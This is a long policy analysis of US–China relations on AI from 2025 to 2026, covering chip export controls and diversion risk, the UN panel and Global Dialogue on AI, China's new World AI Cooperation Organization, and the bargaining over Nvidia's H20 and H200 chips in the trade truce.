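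Selling more chips abroad also creates more places from which they can be diverted to China, or where Chinese companies can rent them. Chinese companies already use a lot of computing capacity abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security limited sales to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it named five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

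Supporters of the Gulf deals answer that the security conditions address this risk. Their argument is strongest on smuggling, because an American company running a data center would notice if thousands of chips disappeared, and two-thirds of Qatar's allocation is for American operators. Renting is harder to police because the chips never move. A Chinese laboratory could rent computing power through a company registered in a third country, and the operator would discover this only if its customer checks traced the company's real owner.

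The deals also differ in how much control Washington keeps. Under individual licences, officials can stop the next shipment if something looks wrong. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy chips without individual licences, under an arrangement that lasts at least nine months. Washington can reconsider when that period ends, but it can't take back chips G42 has already bought.

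## AI governance at the Paris and New Delhi summits and the United Nations

Many of the countries that Washington hopes to supply with AI also take part in international meetings on how to govern it. At these meetings, the Trump administration has opposed any global authority over AI, while China has called for the United Nations to take a central role and has founded its own organization. The two governments argued most loudly between February 2025 and February 2026, but this does not seem to have much delayed the bilateral talks that their leaders agreed to hold a few months later.

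### Vance's speech in Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a small meeting on AI safety. The French invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and focused on investment and the wider use of AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

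Vice President JD Vance, three weeks into office, went further than his hosts, saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025)). He expected AI to bring a new industrial revolution if countries built enough power plants and chip factories and regulation did not deter risk-taking. He argued that companies asking for regulation are often the dominant ones, so governments should check whether a proposed safety rule would protect the public or the company. Most of his specific complaints were about European laws on online content and privacy, which he said burdened American companies.

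Vance was right that large companies can cope with expensive rules more easily than start-ups. That is a reason to examine who benefits from safety rules, but it does not show that the dangers of AI are small, because a rule can help a dominant company and still be necessary.

Near the end of his speech, without naming China, Vance accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, monitor people and censor speech. He said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, and he warned other governments against buying from them. He compared cheap AI to the subsidized security cameras and 5G equipment that such regimes had exported, and said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would infiltrate the country's information infrastructure.

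DW connected this warning to DeepSeek, which had released R1 for free the month before. The comparison with 5G fits DeepSeek's app better than its downloadable model, because a ministry can run the model without giving a Chinese company access to its network. Vance's warning was nevertheless an early version of the case for exporting American AI, and the administration created a program for such exports five months later.

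### The Paris statement

About 60 countries and regional bodies, including China, India, Japan and most of Europe, signed the AI Action Summit's final *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. The statement applies only to civilian AI and commits its signatories to little. The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and wanted to help poorer countries develop their own AI. Nine countries launched a platform for AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories supported research on AI's effects on jobs and energy use. They also reaffirmed a plan, which the UN General Assembly had approved in September 2024, to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

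Washington did not explain its refusal at the time, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That explanation fits Vance's speech and the administration's domestic policy, but it is second-hand.

Britain's objection was almost the opposite. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that her government agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. It declined to sign the main text because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Britain therefore wanted a more specific document on governance, while the United States apparently wanted less governance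 of this kind. The two refusals were not a joint position against China.

Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China. According to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), he said China was willing to work with other countries to safeguard security and share its achievements in AI, in order to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase in Xi's foreign policy. His offer did not include any specific safety measures.

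China gave up very little by signing. The statement did not require governments to test models or disclose what they found, and it left out military AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged countries not to sign because it thought the text was too vague. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Signing also let Beijing contrast its cooperation with the American refusal. Three days after the summit, China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought the absence of the United States made Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant.

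China also had a new safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded the same month. CSIS saw it as China's answer to calls for an AI safety institute, though one that works differently from the American and British institutes. It gives foreign experts a point of contact but does not test models itself.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the two bodies the Paris signatories had endorsed.

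| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | governments, companies, researchers and other interested groups |
| Task | to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | to discuss cooperation, including on safety, human rights, open models and help for poorer countries |
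| Timetable | one main report a year, and up to two sessions a year with the General Assembly | up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Product | a summary of the evidence that does not prescribe policy | a summary written by the two co-chairs |

The UN secretary-general picks the panel's candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Members have to disclose financial and other conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. This limit makes it harder for either government to dominate the panel, but because their countries build most of the strongest models, it also makes it likely that few members have worked on the most advanced systems.

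Neither body can regulate anything. Suppose an American company found that its newest model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If researchers published the finding, the panel could describe it in its next annual report, and the Global Dialogue could discuss it during a two-day meeting. But the panel could not inspect the model, demand the company's test results or delay its release.

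Both bodies also have to stay out of military matters, so they cannot take up autonomous weapons or the role of AI in nuclear decisions, the one subject on which Biden and Xi had reached a commitment. Neither body has a dedicated budget. The secretary-general has to support them from the UN's existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

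The resolution's most ambitious provision asks the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. These would feed into a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital technology that first called for the two bodies. The Assembly can also reconsider the two bodies' terms during that review. The common understandings would not be binding, but countries might cite them for years, even if other governments disliked them.

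The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States did not formally oppose it. American diplomats were willing to stand alone at the same meeting, where they forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Perhaps they did not yet think the AI bodies were worth opposing. Within a month the administration was attacking the whole idea of global governance.

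### Kratsios and Ma at the Security Council

A Security Council debate on AI that South Korea convened on 24 September 2025 offers the clearest comparison of the two governments' positions. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, spoke first, followed immediately by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Both speeches are in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, a transcript made by speech-recognition software.

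Ma supported a central role for the UN in governing AI and welcomed the panel and the Global Dialogue. He wanted AI to remain under human control and asked major countries in particular to be prudent about its military uses. He also opposed technological barriers and overly broad definitions of "national security", and repeated Beijing's usual complaint about a "small yard with high fences". He said China would offer developing countries 200 training programs on AI and the digital economy.

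Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. He thought broad regulation would hold back innovation and make it more likely that someone would use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" among the ideological fixations he thought endangered progress. Instead of global rules, he offered partners American technology, including the full-stack export packages, to build their own AI industries.

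His description of international control did not match the bodies that the UN had just created, which cannot control anything. A better argument behind it is that each country has one vote in the General Assembly and most have no leading AI company, so a majority could gradually build up expectations about how American companies should behave. Washington would then have to comply or keep explaining why it hadn't. An American official who foresaw this might sensibly object before the expectations formed.

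China's position also suits its interests. It has good relations with many developing countries and often speaks alongside the Group of 77, their main negotiating bloc at the UN. It can cite UN texts against American restrictions, as it did with its 2024 resolution. Ma's commitments on safety were much less specific than his complaints about trade. For instance, he wanted to prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention, but that description might not cover a weapon that selects its own targets after a soldier switches it on.

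The two men's views overlapped a little. Kratsios acknowledged that misuse of AI could weaken deterrence and be destabilizing, which is close to Ma's worry about an arms race. He also said that progress depended partly on "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". He therefore objected to international organizations but left room for agreements between governments. The United States took the same position in a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said it was ready to work with other countries on innovation.

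The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noticed a change of tone from earlier American statements at the Council. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* attributes the change partly to the administration's doubts that AI poses risks large enough to justify global rules. That seems right, but those doubts cannot be the only reason, because the administration's AI Action Plan had warned two months earlier that advanced models might help people make biological weapons.

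In 2025 Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The treaty has no inspectorate, and verification is difficult because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also be used to make weapons. AI might help by searching trade records, satellite images and scientific papers for activity that does not fit a laboratory's stated purpose. But governments would have to agree on what data to share and who would judge a suspicious result, and China would be unlikely to accept an accusation from a system that only Americans could examine. The proposal therefore needs some of the international institutions that Kratsios distrusted, and it is hard to reconcile with a total rejection of global governance.

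The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue at a meeting the day after the Council's debate. Delegates discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but not military questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Axios (2025) concluded from Kratsios's speech that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters. That reading was reasonable, though the speech did not rule out an agreement with China alone.

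### The panel vote and the New Delhi summit

The administration moved from criticism to formal opposition in February 2026. The secretary-general had chosen 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote and could have appointed its members the same way, but on 12 February the United States requested a recorded vote. It voted against the appointments, which passed by 117 to 2.

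Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel itself but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions. Britain, which like the United States had not signed the Paris statement, neither voted against nor abstained. Its representative asked the panel to publish its rules for weighing evidence and settling disagreements.

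The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She did not object to any particular expert. China's representative asked the panel to make help for developing countries a "core issue" and to take account of countries at different stages of development. That is a legitimate subject for the panel, but it shows that Beijing wanted more from it than research on dangerous AI.

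The vote showed how isolated Washington was but changed nothing else. The members began their three-year terms the same day, and Spain offered to host their first in-person meeting.

Eight days later Kratsios led the American delegation at the AI summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit. He restated his position more bluntly, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI", and added that bureaucracies and centralized control would not lead to a brighter future (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In September he had directed this rejection at international bodies that sought control, but he now rejected global governance in general. He spoke before the leaders issued their joint statement, so his remarks reflect American policy rather than a dispute over that text.

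The Global Dialogue's first regular session was due in Geneva later in 2026, alongside a large annual AI conference held by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The main formal task of its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, was to choose the topics and write a summary, so the session could not impose new obligations on the United States or China.

### China's governance plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

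China was meanwhile building an institution outside the UN. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, within a week of the American AI Action Plan. The names are similar, but the Chinese plan was addressed to other governments and offered them a program for cooperation. At the Security Council, Ma presented the plan and China's 2024 UN resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI as parts of the same campaign.

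At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, that AI could become a monopoly. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, joint research and shared open-source models among the things WAICO would offer. Li's warning had some merit because a few American companies controlled the strongest models. But Chinese companies were already releasing their models for free, so developing countries could get one without joining WAICO. They were more likely to need chips, electricity and trained people.

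For a year after China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the body had no announced members. Xi promoted it himself at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025, two days after he and Trump agreed on their trade truce in Busan. Chinese officials said in June 2026 that they were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

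On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The African and Asian founders included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Eight more countries soon joined, bringing the total to 37. In early August the organization was still settling its leadership and rules, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

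This was a respectable start, but WAICO had much less support than the UN panel. At least 80 of the 117 countries that voted in February to appoint the panel's members had not joined WAICO by August. Because the United States is not a member, WAICO also has no obvious way to influence OpenAI or Anthropic, which develop some of the most powerful models. It could have more influence on technical standards and training in its member countries.

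*From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, the Tsinghua center that takes part in the Brookings dialogue, reports that China offered 5,000 places on AI courses for people from developing countries when the organization was launched. These courses could compete with the American export program more directly than any declaration, because an Ethiopian engineer who learns to build software on a Chinese model in Shanghai may well choose the same model at home.

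China's call for the UN to lead is in some tension with its founding of WAICO, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as an independent body outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which helped Beijing present WAICO as a complement to the UN's work. China could also point out that the UN bodies meet briefly and have little money, whereas WAICO will have a permanent headquarters. But a headquarters in Shanghai gives China advantages that it does not have in Geneva or New York, where it must negotiate with European governments that care more about human rights. Beijing probably wants to use the UN for legitimacy and WAICO for projects over which it has more influence.

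### Effect on the bilateral talks

The timing gives little reason to think these disputes delayed talks between Washington and Beijing. The United States forced the vote on the UN panel in February 2026, and about three months later Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. China founded WAICO in July, while officials were preparing for September talks. The two leaders agreed on the Dialogue in the same month that Trump used a UN speech to rename AI. Neither government seems to have made the other's position on global governance a condition for meeting.

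This may be because each government wanted different things from multilateral talks than from bilateral ones. China gains support among developing countries when it defends the UN, and it can do so whether or not it is talking to the United States. Washington objects to a global authority over American companies, but a direct line to Beijing for reporting AI incidents would not create one. The UN bodies could not easily have handled such reports because they meet too rarely to respond to an emergency and cannot discuss military AI.

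The administration's skepticism about AI risk probably kept it from reviving the Geneva talks in 2025. It also explains much of the administration's hostility at the UN. On this view, the quarrel at the UN and the lack of bilateral talks had a common cause, and neither caused the other. Timing alone, however, cannot rule out that the talks would have started sooner in a friendlier atmosphere.

The disagreement could still make the talks less productive. At the Geneva meeting in 2024, the Chinese delegation used part of the only official session to ask for the UN to lead, and future Chinese delegations could do the same. The two governments are also somewhat out of practice at working together on AI texts since they backed each other's resolutions that year. A neutral summary of what researchers know about dangerous models would be useful to negotiators who distrust each other's tests, but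 American officials will find it awkward to use the UN panel's reports for this after voting against the panel.

These drawbacks are probably modest. In 2024 the two governments cooperated at the UN but still failed to hold a second round of AI talks. They agreed to resume the talks in 2026, after a year of open disagreement at the UN.

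## AI chips in the trade negotiations

The two governments held no official talks on AI risk in 2025, but they bargained over AI chips as part of their tariff conflict. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July and approved the far more powerful H200 in December. China used its control over rare earths as leverage in return, and later kept most of the H200s out of the mainland. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Neither government has published anything that shows an exchange of chips for a commitment on AI risk.

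### What each side can withhold

Chip licences are useful in negotiations because a few officials can grant or refuse them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues them and can change its licensing policy without asking Congress. Its H200 rule took effect on the day of publication because US export control law exempts such rules from the usual notice and public comment. For the H20, the administration simply informed Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence.

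Blacklisting a company takes longer. Commerce leads a committee that includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments and consults the Treasury when appropriate, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce has similar powers over rare earths and other minerals, and it can hurt American companies faster than US chip controls can hurt Chinese ones. A car-parts factory in Ohio, for example, might need magnets that contain a Chinese rare earth. If the ministry delays the supplier's export application, the factory may use up its stock within weeks and stop work, and a new refinery would take years to build. A Chinese AI laboratory that cannot get H200s falls behind over months, because it can keep using its old chips, rent others abroad or buy from Huawei.

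This gives China more leverage than the United States in a short confrontation. Using that leverage weakens it, because every cut-off gives other countries a reason to pay for alternative supplies. On the trip that produced the Busan truce, Trump also signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand.

### The H20 and the 15% arrangement

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China, reducing its processing power to stay within the 2023 American export controls. In April 2025, at the height of the tariff conflict, the administration began requiring a licence to export it, which stopped sales. That month China restricted exports of several rare earths and banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities.

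In May, negotiators in Geneva lowered tariffs on both sides by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The White House's *Art of the Deal*, a summary of that agreement, mentions neither chips nor rare earths. In July the administration said it would license the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the decision to an agreement with China over rare-earth magnets. This is the clearest case of Washington using a chip licence to bargain. It restored access it had withdrawn three months earlier, in return for minerals that China had sold freely until that spring.

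In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips it had just allowed them to sell to China. The arrangement raised a legal problem because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also weakened the argument that the controls existed purely for national security, since paying the government a share of the revenue does not reduce the risk from exporting the chips.

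Chinese authorities were wary of the H20's return. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including whether it could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator may have wanted an excuse to help Huawei, but its concern had some basis, because eight days earlier the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring ways to verify the location of American chips. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

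### The Busan truce

On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule known as the affiliates rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List, the department's trade blacklist, could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that was not on it. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, potentially covering thousands of businesses. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths that applied worldwide.

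Trump and Xi suspended both measures when they met in Busan on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* gives the American account of the terms, of which these were the most important:

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| suspends the October controls on rare earths | suspends the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025 |
| issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | cuts its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points |
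| ends its investigations of American chip companies | keeps its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
| buys at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 | suspends measures against Chinese shipping for a year |

A general licence lets exporters ship a category of goods without a separate application for each sale. The White House calls this the "de facto removal" of controls China had imposed since 2023. It also says China will "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, but the detailed list describes a smaller concession, because China could restore a measure it had only suspended.

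The document does not mention the H20, the H200 or any other AI chip, but Washington did suspend an export control, the affiliates rule, to restart mineral shipments. Biden's officials had ruled out negotiating over "technology protection policies" at their 2024 AI meeting with China, but Trump's officials were now doing so in trade talks.

The truce held for a year, and both governments then renewed it for a short time. Officials spoke by video on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) put off the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China had extended its suspension of the controls on the 16 American entities by two months. In the state-run Global Times, Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs,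 unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reported that Beijing had also extended pauses on tariffs, port fees and measures against 11 other companies. Chinese experts quoted in the article urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Because the extensions are short, both governments could restore their measures a few weeks after the leaders' next meeting, expected in Miami in mid-December.

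### The H200 and the 25% charge

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications and includes the B300, Nvidia's most powerful chip on sale at the time.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit calculations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Score under US rules |
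|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | about 2,400 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | about 15,800 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 8.0 | at least 36,000 |

The last column is "total processing performance", or TPP, which American rules use to rank chips. It multiplies trillions of calculations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so the H200 scores 1,979 × 8. The H200 does nearly seven times as many calculations as the H20, and the B300 more than twice as many as the H200. The H20 comes much closer to the H200 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. It is therefore weak for training models but decent for running them, because the chip has to fetch a model's parameters repeatedly as it generates an answer.

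The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out Trump's decision and took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B300 does not.

An exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers. It can ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory has to carry out tests in the United States on samples from every shipment.

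This last condition helps explain how the government collects its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier review covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to import the chips there before sending them to China. The government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional problem that a tax on exports would raise.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. If the customs value equalled the sale price, the US government's 25% share was $600 million. At the earlier rate of 15%, it would have been $360 million. The actual receipts may differ, because the customs value can be lower than the final price and some of the chips may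 have entered the United States in an earlier quarter.

### Why so few H200s reached China

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. China's government then became the main obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Beijing partly loosened its import block in the summer of 2026 but still required most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

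The stockpile is very large by Chinese standards. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would have about seven times the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed the American controls and only Beijing was still blocking them.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason. So many chips were already waiting in Hong Kong that there was little point in sending more, and political opinion in Washington had also turned against the sales that week.

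Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind, AsiaOne reported. He is right about Beijing's aim, but "orders" is misleading, because Reuters found that Chinese technology companies wanted the chips and their government withheld approval. Sales were also substantial, at $2.4 billion in a quarter. That would come to only $4,000 a chip if it covered the whole stockpile, an implausibly low price, so Nvidia must have sold many of those chips in other quarters or not yet counted them as sold.

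### The restrictions of November 2026

The H200 policy dealt with chips that Chinese companies buy, but those companies could also rent chips in other countries, including models too powerful for Washington to license for China. Since November 2023 a Chinese-owned company had needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, and the bureau restated this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. However, a company based in Singapore could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

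The bureau announced a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million.

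The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. If a Malaysian data center rented 500 H200s to Alibaba, their combined score would be 7.9 million and the rule would not apply. With 1,000, the score would be 15.8 million, and Nvidia or a dealer that knew of the arrangement would need a licence to supply the data center. The operator could not avoid the rule by splitting the work between two sites, because the rule adds together data centers that are linked to work as one. The threshold is low, at about 1% of the computing power at Horinger.

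Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if their suppliers file regular reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which is a large exception for a customer like ByteDance.

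The licence requirement applies when the seller has "knowledge" that a data center will serve such customers, which leaves a loophole for renters that hide their real owners. The bureau threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Before the rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

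### Treasury against Commerce

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The wording suggests that the bureau may have wanted to put on record that the policy was not its own.

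The quarrel concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and rents computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. On 13 November, Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). He spoke the day after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid allegations about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, which had made Commerce's inaction a public issue.

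Curi and Caputo report that Bessent had already confronted Lutnick at a White House meeting on 5 November. The Commerce Department denies that this conversation took place. The reporters' sources also say that Lutnick spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. These are anonymous accounts from one side of a rivalry that goes back to the presidential transition, when both men wanted the Treasury job.

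Other evidence makes the motive believable. Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year, roughly the period of the truce. Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In a joint statement that day, the Commerce and Justice Departments replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025 and that the Justice Department was now leading a criminal inquiry. The government had therefore been investigating the company but had left it off the Entity List while the truce was in force.

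By 20 November Bessent was playing down the split, saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Many members of Congress disagree. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Senate bills would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. If a president needed Congress's consent, it would be harder to promise chips or threaten to withhold them during a negotiation.

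### Do chip sales buy anything lasting?

Huang argued for years that selling chips to China made commercial sense. He said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that sales to China help pay for Nvidia's next design and leave Huawei with fewer customers to learn from. It also applies the reasoning behind the American AI export program, that buyers come to depend on American technology, to a rival.

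China's behaviour since 2025 is strong evidence against the argument that selling it chips gives the United States influence. A supplier gains influence only if the customer becomes dependent, and Beijing has recognised that risk. It questioned the H20 and then stored the H200s in Hong Kong, while letting a few companies have enough chips to keep working. It appears to be using American chips to fill gaps in its own supply until Huawei can replace them.

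The case for stability is stronger. China suspended its harshest mineral controls at Busan and had not restored them a year later, which matters to American factories that use magnets. But the truce more likely held because of the suspended affiliates rule and the lower tariffs than because of the H200. The White House did not list the chip among the terms, and Beijing probably would not have left 600,000 of them in warehouses if it had considered them a major concession.

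Tighter controls did not end the truce either. On 24 November, eight days after the announcement on remote access, China extended its suspension of some controls on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reported. This suggests that Commerce could have acted against Megaspeed earlier without the "blow up" that Lutnick reportedly feared, but it is only one episode, and Beijing may be waiting until Miami to respond.

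Opponents of the sales want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power and preserve the American lead. They can cite the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate that selling China millions of H200s would give it more computing power than it could produce itself for years. The trade is also harder for the United States to reverse, because it cannot take back chips already running in China or models trained on them, while China can restore its mineral controls with a single notice.

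Supporters can answer that chips age quickly. The H200 was already a generation old when Trump approved it, so selling it reduces the American lead by less each year. That argument is fair for a limited number of chips but much weaker for millions, because a laboratory can make up for slower chips by using more of them. In practice, China's import policy has limited the damage more than the American volume cap has. If Beijing released the stockpile, Washington would have given up a good deal of its advantage in computing power in return for a tariff payment.

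### Whether chips were exchanged for a commitment on AI risk

The published record contains no sign that the United States traded export-control concessions for Chinese commitments on AI. It allowed H20 sales to China to resume in connection with a deal on rare-earth magnets, and Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China. At Busan, the United States suspended the affiliates rule in return for Chinese concessions on minerals and other trade issues. The White House's list of Chinese commitments covers fentanyl, soybeans and shipping, but not AI.

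The January 2026 rule on the H200 comes closest to addressing AI risk, since it requires Chinese buyers to control who uses the chips and excludes military users. But its conditions apply to companies, and it does not require the Chinese government to test its models, report accidents or limit its armed forces' use of AI. Reuters reports that Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing arrangement, while Technopolis News credits Trump and Huang with it. If Reuters is right, China may have given something in return, but neither government has said what.

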